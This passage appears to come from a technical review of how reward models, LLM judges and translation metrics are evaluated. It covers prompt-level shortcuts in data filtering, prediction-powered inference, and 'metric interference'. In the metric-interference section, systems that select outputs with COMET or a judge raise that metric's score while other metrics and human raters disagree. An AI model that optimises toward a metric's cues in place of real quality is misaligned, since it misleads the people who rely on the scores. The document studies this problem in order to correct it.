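With the original scores, the answers kept by the six reward models had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings. Subtracting the averages lowered the result for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A Skywork model lost the most. The subtraction replaced half of its selected answers, which had an average rating of 3.31, with answers that had an average rating of 2.65. Its overall average therefore fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33 points, about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

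Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. For all six reward models, the subtraction also lowered the share of answers that met checkable instructions, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, which were scored by how much of the important content they included, five of the six did worse, though one of these losses was within the margin of error.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then asked how much each reward model could gain by taking more answers from some prompts and fewer from others, without changing its ranking of answers within any prompt. The possible gain was 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the ranking within prompts would have added at most 0.06 more. On this pool, a benchmark of within-prompt accuracy therefore measures the smaller source of possible improvement.

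#### The more accurate model that selected worse data

The second experiment trained new reward models, which allows a cleaner comparison. If a reward model predicts ratings, its average squared error on the answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

spread of the errors around their average + (average score − average rating)².

The first part concerns differences between answers to the same prompt, and the second concerns the prompt's overall level. One version of each model was trained on both parts, another was trained with prompt averages shuffled between prompts, and a third was trained without the second part. Each version was trained five times and tested on 1,123 new prompts.

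| Model and training | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct averages | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B, shuffled averages | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B, no averages | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B, correct averages | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B, shuffled averages | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B, no averages | 0.742 | 3.202 |

In every matched pair of runs at both sizes, the version with correct averages selected better answers than the version with the highest accuracy within prompts. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, so the result does not show that accuracy is harmful. When the researchers trained similar models on another dataset, HelpSteer2, the version with correct averages did better on both measures at the larger size. A standard reward model trained on HelpSteer2 preferences had similar accuracy (0.668 against 0.681) but selected answers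 rated 0.18 points lower.

#### Replacing the prompt

A reward model could get the prompt averages right by judging how well the answers fit the prompt, or by following some cue. To find out which, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored the same answers after replacing each prompt with a random one, one with similar wording or the same length, one for a related task, a paraphrase, or a fixed instruction such as "Please respond."

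The six reward models used the prompt. On HelpSteer2, they scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Even pairing the answer with a prompt from a related task lowered the scores by at least one standard deviation.

With the fixed instruction, answers to the same original prompt still received similar scores, but the prompt averages were no longer informative. On HelpSteer, their correlation with the average human ratings was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. So reward models give similar scores to similar answers whatever the prompt, but the part of the prompt average that helps selection depends on the model being given the real prompt.

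Some of the variation in scores between prompts is plainly unhelpful. In HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Most reward models also scored answers lower when the prompt was longer, although people did not. Subtracting the prompt averages removes this kind of cue along with useful information, and on HelpSteer the useful information mattered more.

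None of the diagnostic measures identified the best of the nine evaluators for filtering. The evaluator with the highest RewardBench accuracy, the one with the largest drop for a wrong prompt and the one whose scores varied least between prompts each selected answers rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best evaluator's selection.

Better ratings for the selected data do not necessarily lead to a better chatbot. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained one small chatbot on data selected with the subtraction and another on data selected without it. The two selections differed considerably, but LLM judges preferred neither chatbot. The judges gave inconsistent verdicts on most prompts when the order of the answers was swapped, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. A filter that favours prompts with good answers will also keep more easy prompts, which a developer may not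 want.

Information about the prompt is therefore a shortcut when an evaluator chooses between answers to one prompt, but the evaluator needs it to choose from a pool of answers to different prompts. The pooled correlation that misled the developer in Landesberg's example would be more relevant to choosing from a pool, provided that the human ratings can be compared across prompts.

### Ranking metrics by the annotation they save

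A translation metric can also support human evaluation instead of replacing it. Gao and colleagues apply a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small sample that people have scored with a large one that only the metric has scored. To compare systems A and B, it estimates A's lead as

human lead on the small sample + λ × (metric's lead on the large sample − metric's lead on the small sample).

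Suppose people score 100 segments and A leads by 2.0 points on average. On the metric, A leads by 3.0 on those segments but only by 2.5 on thousands of others, which suggests that the 100 segments happened to suit A. With λ = 0.6, the estimate of A's lead is 2.0 + 0.6 × (2.5 − 3.0) = 1.7.

If the metric favours A by 10 points on every segment, its leads become 13.0 and 12.5, and the estimate is still 1.7. A constant bias towards one system therefore does not change the estimate. The best value of λ, the weight given to the metric, depends on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones. If they are unrelated, the best λ is zero and the metric has no effect.

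When the large sample is much larger than the small one, the metric reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of about r², where r is the correlation across segments between the human differences and the metric's differences. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of annotated segments, so r² is also the share of annotation that the metric saves. Averaging over all pairs of systems gives the prediction-powered saving ratio, the statistic on which both the item-average and the system-average scorer failed:

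PPSR = average over pairs of systems of r(human difference, metric difference)².

If r is 0.63 for every pair, the ratio is 0.40, and 600 annotated segments give the same precision as 1,000 would without the metric. This reduction in annotation is smaller when fewer segments are unannotated. With 200 annotated and 800 unannotated segments, the reduction is 0.8 × 0.40 = 32%.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets by repeatedly hiding most of the human scores. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. With few annotated segments, the standard significance test can find differences too often, so they offer a permutation test for that case.

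The ratio also separates metrics well. On Japanese to English at WMT23, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed significantly under the ratio, compared with 338 under soft pairwise accuracy. The ratio's rankings are most similar to those of segment-level statistics, especially PDP.

A sentinel metric that sees only the translation, and whose score differences correlate at 0.3 with the human score differences, would reduce the human annotation needed by 9%, even if part of that correlation came from a cue. That saving is fair, because the human scores correct for the cue's average effect and the saving reflects only the precision the metric adds.

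### When developers tune systems on the metric

A cue that does little harm in a test can do more once developers use the metric to choose translations. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unrelated cue, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its correlation with quality is 0.89, which would look excellent. If a system writes 20 translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest score, the average score rises by about 2.09, but quality rises by only 1.67. The metric overstates the improvement by 25% because the selection also favours translations with a lot of the cue.

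Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They studied two ways a metric can influence the translations it later scores.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by highest score from CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. On English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had scored highest. But the metrics mostly gave higher scores to models trained on filtered data than to those trained on random data, so the bias mainly made it harder to tell which filter was best.

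The second experiment used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the candidate translation that a metric scores highest on average when the other candidates serve as references. The language model Tower v2 7B generated 20 candidates for each segment. The table compares the selected translations with the model's default output for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Translation | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
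|---|---|---|---|
| Default output | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Selected with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Selected with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people almost certainly prefer the new system, but here the other two metrics got worse. LLM judges behaved the same way. On Chinese to English, selecting with Prometheus 2 raised the judge's own score from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

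A fall in chrF is weak evidence of worse translations, because a good translation can be worded differently from the reference. The human scores from WMT24 are more convincing. Automatic metrics ranked a Tower system that selected its translations with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Compared with GPT-4's translations, its English to Chinese translations also had COMET scores that were too high for their human scores.

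The usual precaution is to tune on one metric and evaluate with another, but this fails if the two share cues. On individual English-to-Chinese segments, selecting translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. In system comparisons involving the tuned Tower system at WMT24, COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828, compared with 0.820 for XCOMET and 0.822 for MetricX, which were not used to select the translations.

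Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human scores. They train a program on translations that no metric selected to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, then replace the tuned system's COMET scores with the predictions. This barely changed accuracy over all comparisons and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 against the strongest rivals. The best of 18 variants reached 0.866 over all comparisons, but picking a variant after seeing the results exaggerates its benefit.

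Prediction-powered inference would correct for the average inflation more directly. If people score a random sample of the tuned system's translations, the inflation affects the metric's scores on both that sample and the larger unscored one, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The organisers would still have to pay for the annotation, and they would need more of it if tuning had weakened the metric's correlation with human scores.
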